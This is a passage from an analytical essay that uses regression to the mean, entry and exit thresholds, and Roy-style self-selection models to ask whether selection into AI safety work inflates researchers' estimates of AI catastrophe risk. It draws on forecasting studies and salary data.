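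These people should not expect their estimates to fall. When they form a second impression, they combine it with the first, and on average the result is still 17%. If they could predict a fall, they would already have a reason to lower their estimate. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues note that fully rational bidders in an auction allow for the winner's curse in advance, without needing to communicate with each other.

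So a field can be heavily selected even if estimates don't fall after people join. But this requires people to know roughly how noisy their impressions are and to remember their first one. If they forget it and correct only the new one, the field's average drops from 17% to 11%.

Ordinary learning can also produce a slight fall in log-odds. Bayes' rule requires a person's expected future probability to equal their present one, but this doesn't hold exactly for log-odds. Someone at 20% who expects to move to either 10% or 30%, with equal chance, is consistent, yet the average of 10% and 30% in log-odds is 18%.

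### What can hide the fall

In the reference case, the predicted fall is 0.86 in log-odds, and fairly ordinary events could cancel it. If a new AI system does something alarming and everyone doubles their odds of catastrophe, that adds 0.69, and the field goes from 31% to 28% instead of to 16%. Most of the regression would then be hidden in survey results. Good news could also cause a fall unrelated to noise.

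Influence inside the field, like alarming news, pushes estimates up. New members hear that their colleagues put the risk at around 31%. If they move halfway from their own fresh estimates towards that figure, their average is 23%. And if people leave once their worry fades, the fall may never appear in the estimates of those who remain.

Shared news is the easiest of these to deal with, because it should affect people outside the field as well. In the reference case, the gap between those who joined and those who didn't shrinks from 3.84 to 2.31, however the news shifts everyone's average. Influence and departures affect only the members, so comparing members with outsiders doesn't help with those two.

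### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The most detailed before-and-after data on beliefs about AI risk come from an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

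Eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, spent eight weeks arguing with eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, while the typical concerned participant spent 31. They used an online forum and had one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person summarised the other's view. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

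| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0 | 6 |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 6 | 4 |

In log-odds, the gap between the two medians shrank by about 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34. The direction of the change fits regression to the mean, since both medians moved towards the middle and no concerned participant raised their estimate.

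However, the 8% figure is not robust. The gap shrank by 17% when measured by each group's average log-odds instead of its median. Most of that shrinkage comes from two sceptics who started at one in a hundred million and one in a billion and both finished at one in a million. Without them, the gap shrank by 4%.

The participants' explanations suggest several causes. One of the two extreme sceptics had mistyped the first forecast, which is passing noise. Another sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, which is influence. A third had been giving a figure about a hundred times higher than the one they got by working through narrower questions, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%.

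The other extreme sceptic discovered the Bayesian argument independently. On a call, they asked how likely their own forecast was to change over the next seven years. They put the chance at perhaps 50%, and said any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised their present forecast might be too low, and multiplied it by ten. Later they raised it again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

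Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said they did so because governments and the public had reacted to AI risk more strongly than they expected in the months after GPT-4's release. A fourth had learned that early humans caused fewer extinctions of related species than the participant had thought. A fifth had put more weight on outcomes in which AI takes over but people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. Most of the fall therefore looks like a response to news or argument. But people whose estimates drift down for no particular reason can usually find one afterwards, so these explanations don't rule out regression to the mean.

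### Why this is a weak test

If the organisers had chosen people by their first forecasts in the project, both groups should have moved a fraction 1 − r of the way towards the pool's mean, and the gap between them should have shrunk by the same fraction. With r at 0.6, the gap should have shrunk by 40%, far more than the 8% observed. But the organisers chose people for views they already held, so any regression to the mean may have happened before the project began.

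The sceptics' estimates may show some regression to the mean. All eleven sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the year before. At the start of the project, two of them gave 1.5% and 3%. Regression could explain these higher estimates, but the new question also counted an unrecoverable collapse, so somewhat higher answers made sense anyway.

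The organisers had no earlier forecasts to use when they recruited the concerned group. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and looked for people they expected to answer above 10%, though three of the eleven gave 10% or less. A reputation for being worried builds up over years, so it mostly reflects a person's lasting view, and the estimates of people chosen by reputation should contain little temporary error that would later fade. Many of the group had also chosen to work on AI safety well before 2023, so any fall in their estimates after that choice had probably ended by then.

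In the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list, the concerned participants' first and last answers correlate at about 0.94 in log-odds. If reliability were that high, the reference field would fall only from 31% to 28%. But 0.94 probably overestimates reliability, because participants were revising an existing forecast rather than answering afresh, and five of the eleven didn't change theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains several estimates from each participant over the eight weeks, which would allow a closer look, but they have the same problem.

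Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Raemon had found that many critics didn't seem to understand the case for AI risk, but here both groups could list the other side's best arguments much as that side stated them. The organisers had picked these sceptics partly for the quality of their written reasoning, so they may not be typical of critics.

Rosenberg and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from worldviews that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on a popular podcast, also traces the dispute mostly to different forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, rather than to moral conflict.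 Differences like these are likely to last, so r is probably fairly high.

Small changes of mind are also normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers amounting to "it's complicated".

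### The tournament and the Harvard audience

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had more people and more time, but its participants persuaded each other even less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

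The tournament's design was good for studying how people influence each other's forecasts. As Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, people first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then revised their forecasts in teams of people like themselves, again in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. If colleagues' opinions strongly influenced estimates of AI risk, the mixed teams should have brought experts and superforecasters closer together.

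Karger and colleagues find the result puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. The two groups did about equally well on the near-term questions that have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so a difference in accuracy is not an obvious explanation.

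However, the stalemate is little evidence for or against regression to the mean. The experts were in the expert group because of their careers, not their first forecasts. Noise in those forecasts hadn't helped to select them, so the model predicts no fall from the first forecast to the last. If an expert's worry had peaked when they chose their field, it would have regressed years before the tournament.

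In the poll at Soares's Harvard talk, the self-selected audience's average estimate was already high and rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, whereas regression predicts a fall. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

Most of the rise presumably came from the event itself, a short talk followed by a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Persuasion could easily have hidden a small regression. Individual shifts are a better clue, because regression would tend to lower the highest first answers and raise the lowest. Kestin and Soares found no clear sign of this, since first answers did not significantly predict who shifted.

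That is weak evidence against passing noise, because the two polls were about an hour apart. Someone who felt gloomy during the first poll probably still felt gloomy during the second, and could easily remember their first answer. Most of the answer options spanned 15 or 20 percentage points, so many small changes would not have registered. People also decided to attend before the first poll, possibly days before, so part of any regression could already have happened by then. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both polls, which adds a second round of self-selection.

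### The data a clean test would need

Researchers have surveyed the same AI experts twice, though not about risk. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares 49 researchers' answers to the same question about high-level machine intelligence in 2016 and 2019. Their median date for a 50% chance of it moved from 2062 to 2076. If optimism about AI draws people into the field, as AI Impacts argues, regression to the mean would also push their forecasts later. But these people were already AI researchers in 2016, so the first survey did not record the estimates that drew them in, and three years of news could explain the change just as well.

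A clean test would have to start earlier, for example with machine learning students who haven't yet chosen a career. Researchers would ask each student for an estimate twice, a few weeks apart and without showing them their first answer, to measure reliability before any selection. They would ask again when the student decided whether to take a safety job, because the formula uses the estimate from that point. A year or two later, they would ask everyone the same question in the same words, including the students who chose other work and those who took a safety job and then left.

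The students who chose other work would show how much news had changed everyone's estimates. To test for influence, the researchers could look at students who applied for safety jobs and narrowly missed out. These students were about as worried as the successful applicants when they applied, but they wouldn't spend the next year among safety researchers. If their estimates fell and the successful applicants' didn't, influence or knowledge from inside the field would be keeping estimates up. But disappointment might also make rejected applicants think less of the cause, so a short interview about their reasons would be useful.

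The same data could show whether people had already corrected for noise. With passing noise, the spread of opinion in the pool stays the same from one reading to the next. If everyone corrects as Bayes' rule requires, the spread grows, because each new impression gives people more reason to move away from the common view. In the earlier example, the spread would rise from 1.44 to 1.61.

The test would have to be large, mainly because so few people join. In the softer version of the reference case, 2% of the pool joins and the correlation between belief and inclination is 0.32. If r is 0.6 and passing noise affects the decision as much as lasting belief does, the field's average should fall from 25% to 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 64 people to join, which means starting with about 3,200 students. If r is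 0.94, the fall is much smaller, and they would need to start with more than 20,000.

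## How the cost of leaving changes who stays

People who leave safety jobs are hard to survey but important to find, because they are the most likely to have become less worried about AI risk. Their number depends partly on how hard it is to leave. Someone who joined when they estimated the risk at 7% probably won't resign when their estimate falls to 6%. Their *exit threshold*, the estimate below which they leave, is normally lower than their entry threshold.

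### Costs in both directions

Changing occupation can mean moving house, and *The Performance of Recent Methods for Estimating Skill Prices in Panel Data* (2021) notes that the expense and stress of moving may matter as much as wages. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who has saved enough to spend six months looking for a safety job. Each month costs her income and damages her prospects in her old career. She will probably fail, but in the example the job is attractive enough to make the attempt worthwhile. According to the post, the problem is likely to be milder for people early in their careers.

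If Alice gets a job and later comes to think the risk is only 4%, going back would be hard too, because she would lose the seniority she had built up and some of her old skills might be out of date. *Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities* (2026) is a mathematical model of a worker who can move repeatedly among several jobs before retirement. It lets the cost of a move depend on its direction, which seems right for AI safety. A software engineer can probably return to industry more easily than a philosopher who has spent five years on AI policy can return to a university.

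By leaving, Alice also gives up the chance to wait for more news. Next month's news may bring her estimate back to 10%, and if she has already left, she will have to go through another job search to return. The more her estimate is likely to change, the more reason she has to wait.

### Dixit's model

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm deciding when to enter and leave a market. The price of its product, P, follows a random walk, so nobody can predict its next move. An active firm pays running costs of w a year. Entering the market costs k, leaving costs l, and a firm that leaves and returns must pay k again.

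A simple rule would be to enter when the price covers the running costs plus the interest on k, and to leave when it falls below the running costs minus the interest on l. With an interest rate of i, those prices are w + ik and w − il.

The simple rule leaves out the value of waiting. An idle firm can enter later if the price rises, and an active firm can leave later if the price falls. Each holds something like a *call option*, the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price. Entering uses up the idle firm's option. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* treats this lost option as a cost of investing, like the cost of a machine or factory.

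So the value of being idle and the value of being active both depend on the current price. If the price has no upward or downward trend and typically moves by a proportion v each year, they are

value when idle = B × P^b

value when active = (P − w)/i + A × P^(−a)

where b and −a are the two solutions of ½v²x(x − 1) = i. The terms with B and A are the values of the options to enter and to leave. The firm enters at a high price P_H, where being active is worth exactly k more than being idle, and leaves at a low price P_L, where being idle is worth exactly l more than being active. At both prices the two values must also change at the same rate as P moves, or the firm could do better by switching slightly earlier or later. These four conditions determine A, B, P_H and P_L.

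Suppose running costs are 1, the entry cost is 4, the interest rate is 2.5%, v is 10%, and the firm can leave for free. Under the simple rule, the firm enters at a price of 1.10 and leaves at 1.00, but under the full solution it enters at 1.47 and leaves at 0.77. Between 0.77 and 1.47, the firm keeps doing what it was already doing, which economists call *hysteresis*. Dixit found that even small entry and exit costs produce a substantial gap between the entry and exit prices. If the entry cost in this example falls tenfold, to 0.4, the firm enters at 1.17 and leaves at 0.87, which removes only a little over half of the gap.

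In Alice's case, her estimate of the risk takes the place of the price, and it should also move unpredictably if she follows Bayes' rule. If she would find safety work and her old job equally worthwhile at an estimate of 4%, she might join only when her estimate rises to 7% and leave only when it falls to 2%.

Real firms fit the model only partly. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, found that uncertainty discourages firms from leaving an industry, but only if entering and leaving are expensive. Elfenbein and Knott (2015), in *Time to exit*, studied US banks between 1984 and 1997. The pattern of closures was consistent with banks rationally delaying exit while they learned how good they were, but not with banks staying open to avoid paying to re-enter. Safety researchers may also stay while they find out whether they are any good at the work, whatever they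 think of the risk.

Research may be an exception. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a firm running a research project with unpredictable results, and finds that the firm may abandon the project while still expecting a profit. The exit threshold must still be below the entry threshold, or the firm would stop as soon as it started, but the gap could be much narrower than in Dixit's model.

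### Costs ahead and costs already paid

Once Alice has the job, her six months of savings are gone whether she stays or leaves, so they shouldn't affect her decision. Economists call such spending a *sunk cost*. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) gives examples such as a firm's spending on market research and advertising for a new brand, which it can't recover if it leaves the market.

She should weigh only the burdens still ahead of her, namely retraining for other work and getting back in if she changes her mind. This is easy to get wrong because the same six months can appear both as time already spent, which is irrelevant, and as time needed to return, which is a good reason to hesitate before leaving.

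Suppose two safety researchers have the same estimate, skills, prospects and bank balance, but one paid for their own retraining and the other had a grant. If they are rational, they will have the same exit threshold. If the one who paid stays longer, they are committing the sunk cost fallacy.

People may also hesitate more than they should for other reasons. In an experiment reported in *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021), people struggling with a decision flipped a coin. On important questions, such as whether to quit a job, those whose toss favored a change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss favored carrying on as before. In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. If so, safety researchers may stay until their estimates are even lower than their switching costs justify.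 But the participants were already torn, so the results may not apply to people who have never seriously considered leaving.

### Three versions of the reference case

Now give the reference case an exit threshold. As before, everyone above 7% joins, the field averages 31% at the start, and reliability is 0.6. Later everyone has a second reading, and some people leave because of it. These are illustrative calculations, with all averages taken in log-odds:

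| Who leaves | Share who leave | Average of those who stay, when they joined | Their average now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 31% | 16% |
| Anyone below 2% | 14% | 34% | 25% |
| Anyone below 7% | 33% | 37% | 37% |

If nobody leaves, the field's average drops to 16%, as the regression formula predicts. If people leave once their estimate of the risk falls below 7%, a third of the field leaves. The leavers average about 2%, and those who stay average 37%, which is higher than the field's starting average. With an exit threshold of 2%, the average is 25%, and more than a fifth of the people who remain now put the risk between 2% and 7%, which is too low for them to join today but not low enough for them to leave.

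In this model, the harder it is to leave, the lower the field's average, because people who stay for the sake of their careers bring it closer to the pool's 5%. By contrast, critics sometimes argue that safety researchers' estimates are too high because their careers depend on the risk being real.

Easy exit also hides the fall in individual estimates. Suppose researchers compare the current estimates of everyone still in the field with the estimates those people gave when they joined. With an exit threshold of 7%, the average is 37% both times, because the people whose estimates fell most have left and the rises and falls among the rest cancel out. The researchers would see no regression to the mean, even though 40% of the original variation was temporary noise. With an exit threshold of 2%, they would see the average fall from 34% to 25%, which in log-odds is half the true fall.

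Temporary swings in people's estimates also make 7% a poor exit threshold. Nearly half of the people who leave at that threshold have a lasting estimate above 7% and are having an unusually optimistic month. These mistaken exits make up 15% of everyone who joined. An exit threshold of 2% reduces that share to about 4%, but the field then also keeps people whose lasting estimate is below 7%.

Suppose instead that everyone had allowed for noise before joining, so that the field's average estimate started at 17% and members did not expect their estimates to fall. New evidence would still move some of them below 7%. If those people, about a sixth of the field, left, the average would rise to 22%.

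### Newcomers and veterans

The three versions assume that nobody joins after the first reading. If people can instead join or leave freely as their estimates cross 7%, those who leave are replaced by an equal number whose estimates have newly risen above it. The field stays the same size and its average goes back to 31%, but the newcomers average 21% and the veterans 37%. Someone comparing the two groups could easily conclude that working in the field makes people more worried, although nobody has influenced anyone else.

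In Boyan Jovanovic's 1979 model of the labour market, which *Human Capital in Context* (2026) summarises, workers and firms gradually learn how well they suit each other. Bad matches end, so people who have been in a job for a long time are mostly suited to it and become less and less likely to leave. Similarly, in the reference case with an exit threshold of 7%, a third of the original members leave after the second reading, but only 23% of the rest leave after the third.

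It is hard to tell which version is closest to the real field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of people who had completed MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Only 46% replied, and 78% of those were doing alignment work. Depending on what the rest were doing, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. That range includes both the 67% who stay when the exit threshold is 7% and the 86% who stay when it is 2%. Former trainees may also leave because they can't find a job, regardless of their estimates. Even deciding who has left can be difficult. One of the three respondents who said they worked on AI capabilities described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

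### Founders who learn before and after they start

In *The Impact of Learning and Overconfidence on Entrepreneurial Entry and Exit* (2018), Daniel Elfenbein and colleagues use their computational model to show that sensible decisions about leaving can look like bias too. Hart Posen, a co-author of the paper, describes the founders in the model in Becker's *Why Deep Learning May Hold the Key for Early-Stage Entrepreneurs* (2019). A founder has an idea while working at a day job and spends several months or a year finding out whether it is any good, then decides whether to launch and, after launching, whether to continue. Before the launch, the evidence comes from prototypes and focus groups, which are harder to interpret than sales.

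In the model, fully rational founders still look overconfident, seem to give up too late, and persist longer when entry costs more. The apparent overconfidence comes from selection, as in Hogarth and Karelaia's model. The apparent delay could come from the encouraging evidence that led founders to launch. When sales disappoint, a founder can weigh them against months of earlier good news, while an observer who sees only the sales will think the founder should have quit already.

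In the reference case, higher entry costs make members more likely to stay even though no one cares about past spending. The pattern looks just like the sunk cost fallacy, but it comes from the thresholds for joining and leaving. Suppose joining becomes more expensive and the entry threshold rises from 7% to 20%, while the exit threshold stays at 2%. After the second reading, 9% of members leave instead of 14%, because people who needed a higher estimate to join must lower it further before they leave.

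In the model, the biased founders most likely to enter are those whose biases do the most damage after entry. Elfenbein told Washington University in St. Louis that the worst founders are too optimistic about their prospects and too sure of what they know, so they learn slowly. Founders who are a little too optimistic but overreact to news do almost as well as perfectly rational ones, because they are quick to close a bad business.

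Exit therefore changes which biases are common among the founders who remain, presumably because those who react quickly leave first. In AI safety, people whose estimates swing with every headline are the most likely to drop below an exit threshold. The veterans will then have unusually steady estimates, either because they have thought the matter through or because they ignore new information. Researchers who measured the reliability of estimates by surveying veterans twice would overestimate it for the pool as a whole.

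Posen advises governments to encourage founders to learn for longer before they enter. A similar approach could work in AI safety, such as paying people to study the arguments for a few months before they commit to a career. Their estimates would then contain less temporary noise, so fewer of them would later have to choose between leaving and staying in a job they no longer believe in.

### When the stake changes the belief

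The calculations so far assume that the cost of leaving affects what people do but not what they believe. In *Equity stakes and exit*, Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017) found otherwise in a laboratory experiment. Participants had to work out from noisy results whether their firm was high-profit or low-profit. Some received the firm's profits and decided when to close it, while the others only gave advice. Everyone earned money for accurate beliefs, and nobody could improve their firm by working harder or choosing well.

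The advisers recommended closing low-profit firms at nearly the best time, but the owners kept them open too long. The owners reacted to good news about as much as the advisers did, but less to bad news. The owners' decisions were close to optimal given their beliefs, so the main problem was that those beliefs were wrong.

For a safety researcher, evidence that AI is easier to control than people had feared is like bad news for the firm, even though it is good news for everyone else. If researchers with a lot to lose discount such evidence, their estimates will fall less than they should, and the field's average will stay too high. The cost of leaving therefore lowers the average by keeping researchers who have become less worried, but also raises it by making researchers less likely to become less worried. A survey could compare safety researchers who had similar estimates when they joined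 but differ in how easily they could find other work. If those who would find it hardest to leave are now less worried than the others, the first effect is probably stronger. If they are more worried, the second is probably stronger.

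## Choosing between safety work and other AI work

People who consider joining AI safety usually have another job option, as Alice did when she considered leaving. For many, that option is building AI systems, which tends to pay more. So far we chose a number for the entry threshold in the reference case, but comparing the two jobs explains where the threshold comes from and why it differs between people.

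### Fishers and hunters

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy asked whether the best fishers will fish and the best hunters will hunt if everyone picks the work that pays them more. As Hotz (2011) explains in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, Roy showed that economists were wrong to think they could learn what a hunter would gain from fishing by subtracting hunters' average earnings from fishers'. The comparison fails because the people who fish are mostly those who have reason to expect fishing to suit them.

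Borjas (1987), in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants*, turned Roy's argument into equations for people deciding whether to emigrate. Each person knows what they would earn in both countries. The logarithms of these earnings follow normal distributions, with averages μ₀ at home and μ₁ abroad, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and a correlation κ between them. People move if the gain exceeds the cost. With σ_d as the standard deviation of the difference between the two earnings, and λ as the inverse Mills ratio at the cutoff for moving, the people who move have these averages:

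what they would have earned at home = μ₀ + (σ₀σ₁/σ_d)(κ − σ₀/σ₁)λ

what they earn abroad = μ₁ + (σ₀σ₁/σ_d)(σ₁/σ₀ − κ)λ

The signs of the two brackets determine who migrates. If earnings vary more abroad and the two countries reward similar skills, both brackets are positive, and the migrants are above average in both places. If earnings vary more at home and the skills are again similar, both are negative, and the migrants are low earners who do better where pay is more equal. If the correlation between earnings in the two countries is low enough, the migrants are low earners at home and become high earners abroad. Borjas calls this refugee sorting because it fits people whose skills are no longer rewarded under a new regime at home.

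Pay varies far more in building AI than in safety work, so on money alone safety should attract people who would earn less than average as builders. Suppose log pay has a standard deviation of 1 in building and 0.5 in safety, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two, equal averages and no cost of switching. Half the pool then chooses safety. These people would have earned about half the typical pay in building, and in safety they earn 16% less than a typical member of the pool would. Philosophers who move into AI safety look more like Borjas's refugees, because companies that build AI have little use for most of a philosopher's skills.

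Borjas's formulas rule out a fourth pattern, in which people leave the top of one earnings distribution for the bottom of the other, because nobody would make that move for money. But a well-paid engineer who thinks AI may kill everyone might take a badly paid safety job, so a model of who goes into AI safety has to count belief as part of the payoff.

### Deriving the entry threshold

Measure how attractive a job is in log pay, so that doubling the salary adds ln 2. Safety work becomes more attractive by an amount g for each unit that a person's estimate x rises in log-odds. Building AI may become less attractive, by an amount h, because fewer people want to build something they think is dangerous. Write c for g + h, R for the number of times more that building would pay this person, and q for everything else that favours building, such as enjoying the work or living near a company that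 does it. The person joins the field if

c(x − m) > ln R + q

where m is still the pool's mean, and q is set so that someone at m with equal pay and a q of zero has no preference. Rearranging gives a personal entry threshold:

t = m + (ln R + q)/c

Suppose c is 0.5. Quadrupling the odds of catastrophe adds as much to the case for safety work as doubling its pay. A person with no other preference who would earn 20% more as a builder has an entry threshold of 7%, the same as in the reference case. The threshold rises to 17% if building pays twice as much as safety work, and to 57% if it pays five times as much. If building pays twice as much but the person would give up half their pay to do safety work, the threshold is 5%.

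The threshold also depends on how people feel about building AI. If half of c comes from building losing its appeal, c is only 0.25 for someone without such qualms. With a twofold pay gap, this person's threshold is 46% instead of 17%.

Skill affects the choice through pay, and only to the extent that it raises pay more in one job than in the other. The earlier correlation ρ between belief and inclination to join is now cσ/σ_d, where σ_d is the standard deviation of the difference in appeal between the two jobs, including the part due to belief. Skills that are equally useful in both jobs cancel out, so belief has more influence on the choice. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 in log pay in each job, half the pool joins, and nothing else varies except belief. If the two kinds of skill are uncorrelated, ρ is 0.65 and the field's average belief is 15%. If their correlation is 0.8,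 ρ is 0.88 and the average is 22%. Selection on belief is therefore stronger when the field recruits from people who could do either job equally well.

These formulas assume that people find safety work more attractive the higher their estimate of the risk, which may not be true of those who think catastrophe is nearly certain.

### What a pay gap does to the field's average

A higher salary for building AI raises the level of worry at which each person would choose safety work, so the people who still choose it are more worried. The next table shows this for two versions of the reference case, both with c = 0.5. In the first, everyone faces the same pay gap and has no other preferences between the jobs. In the second, with ρ = 0.32, people's other reasons for choosing a job vary so much that only 2% choose safety work when building pays 20% more.

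| Pay for building, relative to safety | Threshold with no other preferences | Same threshold for all: share who join | Field's average | Many other reasons: share who join | Field's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 50% | 26% | 2.2% | 25% |
| 1.2 times | 7% | 44% | 31% | 2.0% | 25% |
| 2 times | 17% | 28% | 48% | 1.4% | 27% |
| 5 times | 57% | 9% | 80% | 0.7% | 30% |

In both versions, a larger pay penalty raises the field's average and better pay brings in less worried people, but the size of the effect differs. In the second, a fivefold pay gap shrinks the field by about two thirds but raises its average by only five percentage points. People on the edge of joining average 20% in this version, not far below the field's 25%, so gaining or losing some of them barely changes the average. The second version seems closer to reality, since most people who could earn more elsewhere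 also differ from safety researchers in many other ways.

A grant that covers six months of retraining works like better pay. It would draw in people who are not worried enough about AI to pay for the retraining themselves. Borjas (1988), in *Immigration and Self-Selection*, makes a similar argument about the 1965 change in US immigration law, which gave priority to people with relatives already in the country. Relatives can support a newcomer who fails to find work, so people who previously had too little to gain from moving could now take the risk.

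The effect of a change in pay can also be mistaken for a change in belief. If companies raise salaries for people who build AI systems, less worried candidates may take those jobs instead of safety work. The average risk estimate among new safety recruits then rises, and an observer may wrongly conclude that new evidence has alarmed people.

This kind of selection should shift the whole range of estimates, not only the average. *Self-Selection of Emigrants* (2018) proves the equivalent result for Borjas's conditions and tests it on the entire Danish population. At almost every point of the income distribution, emigrants had earned more before they left than people who stayed. In the version of the model where 2% join, about 32% of the field gives estimates above 50%, compared with 11% of the pool, and about 6% gives estimates below 1%, compared with 25% of the pool. A survey that found a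 larger share of estimates below 1% in the field than in the pool would be hard to reconcile with the model.

### Pay in 2025 and 2026

The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, advertised pay of $158,000 to $276,000 for research engineers and scientists in 2025, and up to $420,000 for senior ones. In 2026 it merged its research roles into one, *Member of Technical Staff*, and advertised $286,000 to $503,000, so the top of the range rose by about 20%.

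Government pays much less. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000 for a safety post, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a deadline in June 2026. The institute expects to hire at a level that pays £85,000 to £95,000.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that most researchers at the leading AI companies make around a million dollars a year and a few stars more than $30 million, while a typical postdoc makes about $50,000. In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost an average of £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

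A researcher who could earn a million dollars at a company or $503,000 at METR faces a pay ratio of about two, which gives a threshold of 17% in the illustration. For the AI Security Institute, £95,000 against £2.3 million at OpenAI gives a ratio of 24 and a threshold of 97%. The second threshold is not a literal estimate, because the average cost of OpenAI's UK staff covers all kinds of jobs, the value of shares can change a lot, and most applicants to the institute probably don't have an offer from OpenAI. Those who do and still choose the institute must have strong reasons besides money, or very high estimates of the risk.

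Companies that build AI also employ safety researchers, so the gap is not simply between people who work on safety and people who build AI. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites LinkedIn figures showing that advertisements for AI safety jobs rose 91% in a year. A data scientist on OpenAI's safety team can earn up to $325,000. But several of the jobs the report lists involve child protection or regulatory compliance, which people can do without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Counting these people as part of the safety field would lower the field's average estimate of the risk.

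If pay matters much, safety researchers in government and at nonprofits will probably be more worried than those at AI companies, who give up less pay to do safety work. A survey could check this, but the result would be hard to interpret because some of the most worried people refuse to work for an AI company at any salary, while others join one hoping to influence it.

METR's experience suggests that funding is not the main limit. In 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the funds it needs but can't find enough people. It had 35 staff at the time. The shortage fits the version of the model in which most of the pool wouldn't or couldn't join, but it would also occur if the people METR wants have better offers. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those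 of top AI companies, but total pay could still be much lower because company staff also receive shares.

Some people turn down jobs at AI companies for reasons that have little to do with their estimate of AI risk. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) raises the concern that universities will lose the expertise society needs to govern what the companies build. In the model, this concern corresponds to a low q, which can lead a person with an ordinary risk estimate into safety or policy work.

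### Who becomes an AI researcher

AI researchers made the same kind of choice when they entered their profession, so their average is not a neutral baseline. If h is positive, people with low estimates are more likely to become builders, as Kestin and Soares suspected. Kestin and Soares also suggest that expertise could raise or lower estimates, because AI researchers know the technical difficulties better but may expect AI to be easy to align with human goals.

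Narayanan and Kapoor's opposite expectation is compatible with this if the estimated risk is the chance that AI becomes extremely powerful multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Someone who gives 80% to the first and 10% to the second estimates the risk at 8%, and so does someone who gives 10% and 80%, but the first person has much more reason to work on AI. A career in AI therefore selects for people who think that AI is likely to become extremely powerful and unlikely to then cause a catastrophe, which could raise or lower their average estimate of the risk.

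Even a weak selection effect can matter. Suppose a tenth of the people with suitable technical training become AI researchers, and that those researchers' average estimate of AI risk is 5%. The average among everyone with the training would be about 11% if the correlation between people's estimates and their inclination to enter AI were −0.2, and about 2% if it were +0.2. Nobody has measured this correlation.

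Not everyone who builds AI has a low estimate of the risk. According to 金融界, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control it. Some presumably stay for the pay, or joined before they became worried. But the signatories selected themselves, and their number is little evidence of the average estimate unless we also know how many employees could have signed.

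### Why the remaining pool barely changes

People who leave for safety work take their high estimates with them, and one might expect this to lower the average of those who stay. It does, but by very little if the field is small. The pool's average is fixed, so the joiners' excess must equal the others' shortfall once each is weighted by its share. If a share s joins, those who stay fall short by

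ρσλ × s/(1 − s)

If 2% of the pool join safety work, λ is 2.42 and the shortfall among the rest is 0.05ρσ. In the example where ρ is 0.32, the shortfall is 0.04 in log-odds, which lowers their average from 5% to 4.8%. Even if the 2% who leave are the most worried people in the pool, so that ρ is 1, the rest average 4.5%.

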